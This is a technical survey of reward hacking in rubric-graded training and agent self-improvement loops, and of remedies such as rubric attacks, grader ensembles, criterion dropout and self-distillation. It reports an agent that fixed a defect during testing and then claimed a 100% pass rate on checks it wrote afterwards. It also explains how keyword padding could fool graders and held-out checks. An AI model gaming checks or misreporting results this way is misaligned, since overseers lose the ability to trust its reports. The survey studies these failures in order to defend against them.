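Let *S* be the current prompt, *p* the proposed edit and *S* ⊕ *p* the edited prompt. *M*(*p*) is 1 if the edit passes a set of mechanical checks, *T*(*p*) is 1 if the Teacher approves it, and *R* is the measured pass rate on the training cases. The agent applies the edit only if

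*M*(*p*) = *T*(*p*) = 1,

and keeps it only if

*R*(*S* ⊕ *p*) ≥ *R*(*S*).

The mechanical checks allow one new example and normally two changed instructions. They reject instructions for the agent to open files, browse or run commands, and confirm that the edited prompt still specifies the same output format. The Teacher cannot overrule a rejection. This order also saves money. In one run, drafting and reviewing an edit took about 15,000 tokens, while testing took about 45 million.

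When a suite has at least 20 cases, the system also holds some out from the start. The models that write and review edits never see them, and the coordinating agent sees only their overall pass rate. It issues a warning if the training pass rate rises but the held-out rate does not. Suites can also include a case that no honest agent can pass, such as one whose expected answer treats an ordinary full stop as a serious violation. A perfect score then suggests that the answers have leaked and triggers an audit.

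The report lists 13 rejections and reversals in about 50 rounds of editing. Six were edits that the Teacher had approved but that lowered the pass rate, in one case from 88.9% to 33.3%. Two were edits that broke the limit on examples, apparently because the optimiser's instructions allowed three examples while the check allowed one. The count also includes the emptied rubric, although according to the text only a human audit caught it.

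The rule still depends on the grader and the labels, because they determine *R*. Adding a short passage of keywords that the grader favours could pass the mechanical checks and raise *R*. Deleting the tax rules could do the same if the label is wrong. The held-out rate might also rise, since the same grader marks those cases. The impossible case would not expose the problem either, because an agent that exploits keywords still fails it. In both examples, probably only the Teacher or a person would object.

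On the largest suite, the pass rate rose by 11.1 points on the 81 training cases (nine cases) and by 10.5 points on the 19 held-out cases (two cases). Rerunning an unchanged suite typically moved the result by up to one case, so the held-out gain is weak evidence of general improvement.

The study has a single author and uses one family of models and a private system that others cannot rerun. Most suites have fewer than 20 cases, each pass rate comes from one run, and the study does not compare its loop with one that lacks the safeguards. It still shows that the failures can happen, but not how common they are or how much the remedy reduces them.

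### When bad skills stay in the library

Agents that write their own skills need a way to remove the bad ones. In *Ratchet*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) had a model write skills from groups of similar failures and remove the skills that performed poorly. On 40 held-out programming problems, the pass rate started at about 26% and averaged 33 points higher over the last ten of 100 rounds than over the first ten. A version without skills gained 0.2 points. Removing skills after 20 trials instead of 100, and at a stricter cut-off, eliminated the gain.

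The standard rule calculates (successes − failures)/trials and removes a skill if the result is −0.10 or lower after at least 100 trials. In other words, a skill goes if it passes 45% of its trials or fewer. Programs did the grading in these experiments. If a language model grades instead, the earlier formula for an observed pass rate applies, and a skill with true success rate *s* passes at a rate of

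*s* × TPR + (1 − *s*) × FPR.

A skill that always fails has *s* = 0, so the grader passes it at its false-positive rate. If that rate is above 45%, the loop will keep the skill once its record is long enough. The table applies the formula to several graders.

| False-positive rate | True-positive rate | True success rate at or below which a skill goes |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 45% |
| 20% | 80% | 42% |
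| 20% | 100% | 31% |
| 40% | 60% | 25% |
| 40% | 100% | 8% |
| 60% | 97.5% | Never removed |

A lenient grader harms this rule more than one that is equally likely to err in either direction, because opposite errors partly cancel out. *The Blind Curator* (2026) tested this by adding errors to correct verdicts on report-writing tasks, with a cross-check on code. Skill removal still worked with symmetric errors, but it stopped once false passes exceeded a sharp threshold, and no amount of extra data could restore it. Overall quality fell only when the false passes also hid the failures that the agent would have used to write new skills. Otherwise quality held steady, so a developer who watched only the total score would not notice that removal had stopped.

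Zhang and colleagues prove that their rule keeps performance from falling far below the level without skills, but the proof assumes that the formula estimates a skill's benefit over having none. The formula uses only results with the skill. The rule would therefore keep a skill that cuts an agent's success rate from 90% to 50%, for a score of 0, and remove one that raises it from 26% to 40%, for a score of −0.20.

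A developer may also want to remove skills that a model no longer needs. One published rule removes a skill when the model's scores with and without it differ by less than 0.10. The scores are also close when the model fails both with and without the skill, and Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026) found in *Beyond Gain* that the rule removed 57.5% of the skills in that group. They prefer to remove a skill when the model scores at least 0.8 without it, provided that the skill helps another model on the same task.

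Under that rule, lenient grading has the opposite effect and removes skills the model still needs. Claude Opus 5.5 rechecked 99 verdicts near the cut-off and found that 9% of the full marks it could check lacked support. Wang and colleagues estimate that such errors raise scores near the cut-off by about 0.1.

Some graders have false-positive rates well below the 45% limit. The grader that manages skills in *EvoSpatial* (2026) accepted 9% of unsupported skill uses. But *Competence, Not Accuracy* (2026) argues that a grader without a reference answer can judge a task only as well as it can solve it. If so, a grader with a low average false-positive rate may still have a high rate on the hardest tasks, and the loop would keep bad skills for those tasks.

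An agent can also hide a defect by repairing it during the test. *AEVAL* (2026) describes a skill that failed because a configuration entry was missing. The agent added the entry, ran the skill again and reported a 100% pass rate on checks it had written after seeing the corrected output. A test should therefore record the first attempt and prevent the agent from editing what it tests.

A loop can correct its grading criteria when the environment reports whether a task succeeded. *Skill-V* (Ma, Qian and colleagues, 2026) attaches a rubric to each skill and looks for cases in which the rubric passes a failed attempt or fails a successful one. A model then proposes a revision, which the loop saves as a new version only if the rubric's agreement with past outcomes does not get worse on any of three measures. This method needs a trustworthy report of success or failure, which is seldom available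 for tasks such as planning a walking tour or writing a legal opinion.

### Automated research

Research agents run a similar loop on experiments. They propose an idea, test it, read the score and try again. *Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness* (Tam, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) studied these agents on machine-learning competitions and on code for graphics processors, where programs score every attempt. Even the scoring programs needed safeguards, including checks for prohibited code and for reuse of the reference outputs. The best system earned medals in 16 of 22 competitions.

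That system deletes a stored lesson once the agent has not used it for five attempts in a row. Deletion improved scores by an average of 4.1% over keeping everything, more than merging similar lessons (2.2%) or turning proven ones into permanent instructions (3.0%). The rule doesn't depend on judging whether a lesson is good, so a lenient grader cannot directly disable it. But a misleading lesson will stay if the agent keeps using it.

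Many research questions have no such score, so a model may have to grade the plan or the finished paper. Goel and colleagues' policy produced research plans that included unnecessary work. An agent that revised its plans to satisfy the same training grader would probably add such work too, even if its weights never changed.

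## Ways to limit the damage and what they achieve

The training score is a poor guide to whether a remedy works. In one experiment from *Rubric Dropout*, two policies had nearly the same training score late in the run, 94.8% without the remedy and 95.7% with it. A stronger grader outside the loop scored their answers to other science questions at 50.4% without the remedy and 57.4% with it.

A remedy should improve quality as measured by something the loop did not optimise. The best measures are questions with known answers and experts' judgements. Most of the studies below use another language model to judge quality, and its judgements are weaker evidence if it is related to the training grader. A remedy should also work better than stopping training earlier, which is an easy alternative.

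### Attacking a rubric before training

*Rubric Armor* (2026), by Yang, Zhang and colleagues, describes a method of looking for gaps in a rubric before a policy can exploit them.

1. A model writes a rubric from the request.
2. The same model, now acting as an attacker, writes a response that fails the task but should meet every criterion. It also explains the failure.
3. The training grader marks the response. If every criterion passes, the model checks, without seeing the rubric, that the failure is real and serious.
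4. The model revises the rubric so that the response fails at least one criterion. A review step rejects the revision if it damages other valid criteria.
5. The attacks continue for up to seven rounds, or until three rounds in a row bring no accepted revision.

If the walking-tour rubric contains "The plan includes rest breaks", the attacker might write a two-hour route with one bench at the end. The revised criterion might then require a seat every 15 minutes. The attacker's plan has to pass the grader used in training, so the attack can also expose criteria that this grader applies too loosely.

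On nine sets of response pairs, the grader picked the better response 77.1% of the time with the repaired rubrics and 70.1% with the originals. Rubrics refined with the method from *Chasing the Tail* reached 74.0%. Accuracy was 71.7% when the attacker only described possible flaws, without writing a response. The repair added few criteria, raising the number from 4.4 to 4.7 on JudgeBench.

The benefit depends on which model writes the rubrics. Repairing them raised accuracy on JudgeBench by 11.5 points when Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was the writer, but by only 0.9 points for GLM-5.1, whose original rubrics already gave 85.4% accuracy. The method also requires each criterion to state the facts needed to check it. On questions with one right answer, some of the gain may come from working out that answer while repairing the rubric.

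The team then trained three small policies on 2,000 chat requests. The repaired rubrics gave the best result on 13 of 15 measures. On HealthBench-Hard, a difficult subset with physicians' criteria, the repaired rubrics beat the best alternative by 0.6 to 1.5 points. GPT-4.1 graded all of these tests, and the smaller GPT-4.1-mini graded responses during training. Yang and colleagues call the results indirect evidence that the method reduces reward hacking.

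The same model acts as the attacker, checks the failures and repairs the rubric, so a requirement it fails to recognize will probably stay missing. If it wrongly confirms a failure, the error can enter the rubric. Each rubric needs several rounds of model calls, but the developer runs this process only once, before training.

### Choosing and combining graders

*Judging the Judges* measures how much the choice of grader matters. The team trained the same 4-billion-parameter model with each of five graders, using the same medical rubrics. The model scored 25.7% on HealthBench before training and between 29.6% and 33.9% afterwards, so the best grader produced about twice the gain of the worst. On GPQA-Diamond, the trained models scored between 34.5% and 40.6%, but the range was only 36.1% to 38.4% in a separate test that averaged over ten orderings of the answer choices.

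Averaging two graders' ratings did not beat the better one. The team's method, RaRE, instead gives more weight to a confident grader. Each grader rates a response from 1 to 5, and the method reads the probabilities it assigned to the five ratings. If grader *j* has an expected rating *E_j* with variance Var_*j*, the combined rating is

Σ *c_j E_j* / Σ *c_j*, where *c_j* = 1/(1 + Var_*j*).

Suppose one grader puts all its probability on a rating of 4 for a walking tour, while another splits its probability equally between 1 and 5. The second grader's expected rating is 3, with a variance of 4, so it gets a weight of 0.2, while the first gets a weight of 1. The combined rating is (4 + 0.2 × 3)/1.2 = 3.83, compared with a plain average of 3.5.

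RaRE also drops disputed responses. In the medical runs, if the two ratings differ by more than 1.2 points, RaRE gives the response the average score of the undisputed responses in its group. This makes the response's advantage zero, so it doesn't contribute to training.

| Training grader or pair | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 29.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 33.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 33.9% |
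| Gemini and DeepSeek, plain average | 30.7% |
| Gemini and DeepSeek, disputed responses dropped | 34.7% |
| DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini, disputed responses dropped | 29.5% |
| DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini, weighted by confidence | 33.0% |
| DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini, weighted and dropped | 36.4% |

Neither step worked reliably by itself. Dropping responses that the graders disagreed on helped with one pair of graders, but with the other pair it produced a worse policy than training with either grader alone.

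GPT-4o-mini was also the benchmark's grader, so the team regraded the answers with GLM-5.3-Flash, which had no part in training. RaRE's policy still scored highest (35.5%), followed by DeepSeek's (33.2%). The score of the policy trained with GPT-4o-mini fell from 33.9% to 30.8%, which suggests that the original score partly reflected that grader's preferences. On GPQA-Diamond, RaRE's lead over the best single grader was not statistically significant.

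The threshold for dropping responses also matters. On 1,000 HealthBench prompts, the policy trained with Gemini and DeepSeek scored 31.4% with no responses dropped, 27.3% with 2% dropped and 33.0% with 5% dropped. There is no obvious reason why dropping 2% would lower the score by about four points, so chance differences between training runs may explain part of these results.

Using a stronger grader instead reduced exploitation in Mahmoud and colleagues' runs. In the RaRE experiments, grading 6,400 training responses cost $18.42 with GPT-4o and $4.46 with RaRE's pair of graders, yet the policy trained with GPT-4o as the grader scored only 33.5%. RaRE cannot correct mistakes that both graders make, and it can discard a response when only one grader correctly notices a danger.

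### Leaving out criteria at random

A policy can exploit a criterion more easily if it earns the same reward at every step. Rubric Dropout therefore removes a random share *f* of each rubric's criteria at each training step, always keeping at least three. The reward is

*r* = Σ *m_k w_k s_k* / Σ *m_k w_k*,

where *s_k* is the grader's verdict on criterion *k*, *w_k* is its weight, and *m_k* is 1 if the criterion stays and 0 if it goes. All responses to a prompt face the same remaining criteria in that step, so their scores are comparable.

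Suppose the walking-tour rubric omits its timetable item for one step. Tour A's score changes from 11/14 to 9/12, and tour B's from 12/14 to 12/12. A policy that has learned to attach a timetable to every plan earns no points for doing so in that step.

It is less clear why this should improve the final policy. Let *u* be a response's lead over its group's average, in weighted points, and let *u_k* be the part of that lead from criterion *k*. If each criterion drops out independently with probability *f*, the lead has

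mean (1 − *f*)*u* and variance *f*(1 − *f*) Σ *u_k*².

The factor 1 − *f* is the same for every response, so GRPO's normalisation largely removes it. Dropout therefore barely changes what training rewards on average, but it adds noise, mostly to leads that depend on a single criterion. With *f* = 0.5, a 4-point lead from one criterion has a variance of 4, while a lead of one point on each of four criteria has a variance of 1. This noise may slow the spread of shortcuts, but the team presents that only as an intuition.

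To test the method, the team had two graders mark the same answers to prompts outside the training set every 20 steps. GPT-4o-mini was the training grader, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the reference grader. A constant bias in the reference grader would shift all its scores equally, so it couldn't make them fall while the training grader's scores rose. But the reference grader's errors could still change as the policy's style changed.

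The table gives the reference grader's scores for an 8-billion-parameter policy.

| Subject | Criteria dropped | Peak | Average over steps 400–600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science | None | 67.5% | 50.4% |
| Science | About 30% | 69.4% | 56.8% |
| Science | About 50% | 69.8% | 57.4% |
| Medicine | None | 31.2% | 28.2% |
| Medicine | About 30% | 30.9% | 29.2% |
| Medicine | About 50% | 31.5% | 30.1% |

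Dropout slowed the decline but did not stop it. In science, the policy with 50% dropout finished 16.4 points below its peak, compared with 21.5 points without dropout. Stopping the run without dropout at its peak, near step 200, would have given a better policy than continuing with dropout.

The smaller gains are uncertain because nearly every configuration ran only once. In medicine, a 4-billion-parameter policy scored 26.2% with 50% dropout and 23.2% without it, but a second run with dropout scored 23.1%. Dropping 60% of the criteria slightly lowered the 8-billion-parameter policy's medical score.

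Near-duplicate criteria make independent dropout less effective. If three criteria test the same thing, dropping each with 50% probability removes all three only 12.5% of the time. A version called Block Dropout groups criteria with similar wording and drops each group as a unit. It raised the reference score by a further 0.8 to 2.2 points in five of six settings. In the sixth, the two methods' scores overlapped across repeated runs.

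Neither version needs extra grading during training. The reference grader costs 20 times as much per token as the training grader, so the team used it only for periodic checks.

### Revising the rubric during training

A rubric written before training rarely covers habits that the policy develops later, such as praising its own answers. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* introduces OnlineRubrics, a method that adds criteria as these habits appear. For each prompt, it compares eight responses from the current policy with eight from an earlier version. A language model turns differences that the rubric doesn't cover into new weighted criteria, then removes duplicates. About eight new criteria remain, and they count toward the score along with the original human-written ones.

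A theorem supports adding criteria. Suppose the true reward is a weighted sum of the rubric's criteria and some missing ones with weights *w_I*. The distance between the true training gradient and the one the rubric gives is then at most

‖*w_I*‖₁ √E[‖∇ log *π*‖²],

where ‖*w_I*‖₁ is the total size of the missing weights and *π* is the policy. Finding missing criteria lowers this limit. The theorem assumes correct verdicts and does not cover the harm from adding a wrong criterion.

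OnlineRubrics improved results by up to 8% over the human-written rubrics alone, on tests that included GPQA-Diamond and Arena-Hard. But every new criterion must come from something in one of the two responses, so if neither walking tour mentions steps, the comparison won't produce a criterion about them.

*DR Tulu* (2025) uses evolving rubrics to train a research assistant that searches the web. The assistant must link each non-trivial claim to a retrieved passage, so a grader can check the claim against that passage.

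In *MetaRubric*, Fan and Yoon (2026) combine rubric revision with a stricter way of giving credit. They took 1,000 responses that had earned credit for a criterion and had GPT-5.5 delete everything that met it. GPT-4o-mini still gave credit to 82.0% of the edited responses, and the newer GPT-5.4-mini to 69.8%. Their grader therefore scores each criterion on whether the response satisfies it, whether the required content is present, and whether the evidence supports that content, and it counts only the lowest of the three scores. For example, a tour that scores 0.9 for satisfying the rest-break criterion but 0.1 for naming any breaks gets 0.1.

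After each stage of training, the method gives more weight to groups of criteria that the policy often fails. If *L_g* is the failure rate for group *g* and *L̄* is the average across groups, the group's weight is multiplied by

exp(*η*(*L_g* − *L̄*)),

where *η* sets the size of the change. With *η* = 1, a group that the policy fails 40% of the time, against an average of 25%, gains about 16% in weight. Limits on these changes keep optional items from outweighing essential ones. A model also rewrites unclear criteria. The method accepts a new wording only if it improves agreement with a panel of reference graders on held-out responses and a separate review finds that the requirement has not changed.

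On PubMedQA, a set of medical questions with known answers, a 4-billion-parameter policy scored 72.4% after ordinary GRPO and 78.4% with MetaRubric. Changing the training algorithm to Dr. GRPO, a variant of GRPO, achieved much of the same gain, with a score of 76.6%. On HealthBench-Hard, Dr. GRPO scored 13.3% for accuracy and MetaRubric 13.0%.

The final rubrics were less useful when applied from the start of training than when developed during it. When Fan and Yoon trained a new policy with them, its HealthBench-Hard accuracy rose only from 8.8% to 9.0%, whereas ordinary GRPO with the original rubrics had reached 10.6%. The revisions may suit the mistakes of a partly trained policy better than those of a new one. Fan and Yoon ran each configuration only once, so the comparison is tentative.

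### Penalties for known faults

Developers can also add penalties for faults they already expect. *AdvancedIF* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) adds criteria meant to deter reward hacking. It also trains a rubric writer on a small set of expert rubrics and a grader on human verdicts. Together, these changes raised Llama 4 Maverick's score by 6.7 points on a benchmark with expert-written prompts and criteria, but that figure does not isolate the effect of the penalties.

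A length penalty is simpler because a program can apply it. *Judging the Judges* reports that 43% of one policy's answers reached a 4,000-character limit. With the penalty during training, only 0.2% did, and the HealthBench score on 1,000 prompts rose from 29.6% to 31.4%. In *RUBAS*, Loye, Su and colleagues (2026) train agents to use tools safely and use programs to check all but one type of criterion.

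Penalties work only for faults that someone has anticipated. An exposure audit of the starting policy can help a developer choose which penalties to use, but when Lyu and colleagues blocked one exploited pattern, the policy shifted to another.

### Training without a grader

*Rubric-Guided Self-Distillation* (Rezaei, Mahmoud and colleagues, 2026) removes the grader from training. A model writes much better answers when it can see the rubric, so the paper's method, RGSD, trains the model to write in a similar way without seeing the rubric.

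1. The policy writes one response *y* to a prompt *q*, without seeing the rubric *R*.
2. A frozen copy of the starting model, the teacher, reads the prompt, the rubric and the response. At each position *t*, it gives the probability of every possible next token.
3. Training moves the policy's own probabilities towards the teacher's by reducing

(1/*T*) Σ *D*(*π*(· | *q*, *y*_{<*t*}), *π*₀(· | *q*, *R*, *y*_{<*t*})).

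Here *T* is the length of the response, *y*_{<*t*} is the text before position *t*, *π* is the policy, *π*₀ is the teacher, and *D* measures how far apart their probabilities are. Suppose the policy has written "After the cathedral," in a walking tour. The teacher is given a criterion about rest breaks, so it may assign "rest" a higher probability than the policy does, and training would then raise the policy's probability for that word. GRPO would instead give every word in the tour the same advantage. The self-internalization gap is based on a similar comparison, but it is used as a warning sign of exploitation.

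Across four policies, RGSD raised medical scores by an average of 6.1 points and science scores by 4.9. GRPO, with GPT-4o-mini as the training grader, raised them by 5.9 and 4.5 points. These differences are too small to show that either method is better. With a stronger training grader, GRPO scored 39.2% on one science test, against 35.9% for RGSD, but the comparison in medicine changed little.

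GRPO needed about 1.0 million grading requests for the medical data and 1.6 million for science, while RGSD needed none. The savings in fees may be modest. *Judging the Judges* reports a cost of $0.99 for 6,400 gradings with GPT-4o-mini, or about $155 per million, though longer rubrics would cost more. RGSD also avoids delays from slow or failed requests and requires generating only one response per prompt instead of 16.

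A rubric's flaws remain when the grader is removed. In an audit of medical answers, a language model counted the claims in each answer and checked whether they were true.

| Policy | Claims per answer | Share false |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 15.8 | 30.5% |
| After RGSD | 25.8 | 35.1% |
| After GRPO | 38.4 | 45.1% |

RGSD did much less damage than GRPO, but these figures still imply that false claims rose from about five per answer to nine. The teacher tries to meet every criterion in the rubric, so it can pass on one that is wrong or unbalanced. It is also limited by what the starting model can write when given the rubric. Rezaei and colleagues estimate that their policies gained only about 20% of the teacher's advantage in medicine and 11% in science.

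### Where to spend expert labels

A developer who can afford a few hundred expert judgements could use them to write criteria, check the grader's verdicts or compare versions of the policy. The evidence for each use comes from different models and tasks, so the reported gains don't show which is best.

Having people write criteria helps most when models miss an important requirement, as they often did on RubricBench's safety prompts. But it uses up labels quickly. The training data for OnlineRubrics contains 49,082 human-written criteria for 3,364 prompts, or about 15 per prompt, so 500 criteria would cover only about 34 prompts. Experts' criteria can help with more prompts when they serve as examples for a model that writes rubrics. He et al. trained such a model on a small expert-written set, and *RubricRAG* retrieved physicians' criteria for similar requests.

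Setting weights needs fewer judgements. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (2026) tested a method that asks each person to compare between one and eight pairs of responses. Each answer rules out weights that would reverse the person's choice. For example, if tour A has a timetable, tour B has step-free access, and they are equal on every other criterion, someone who prefers B must give step-free access more weight than a timetable. The weights still needed a separate check against people's judgements.

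Checking a grader's verdicts can help a developer choose or train a grader. *Judging the Judges* suggests that this choice matters, and the OnlineRubrics team compared graders by accuracy and cost before training. A small sample can reveal a very lenient grader, but it won't show which of two good graders is better. If a grader accepts 20 of 100 unmet criteria, the margin of error on that 20% rate is about 8 percentage points. The sample should include the policy's recent responses, since a grader's error rate can change as the policy does.

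Auditing late versions of the policy has strong indirect support. In Rubric Dropout, the ordinary science policy's later average was 17 points below its peak on the reference grader's scores, and Goel and colleagues used a stronger model to choose their stopping point. For an audit, experts could compare answers from an early and a late version without seeing the rubric. With 100 comparisons, a 60% preference for one version has a margin of error of about 10 points, so an audit of that size would detect only a fairly large decline.

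The best first use of the labels is probably a small audit in which experts compare answers and also check some of the grader's verdicts. They can then tell faulty verdicts from a faulty rubric, as Mahmoud and colleagues did with stronger graders, and the developer can use the remaining labels on whichever problem is larger.
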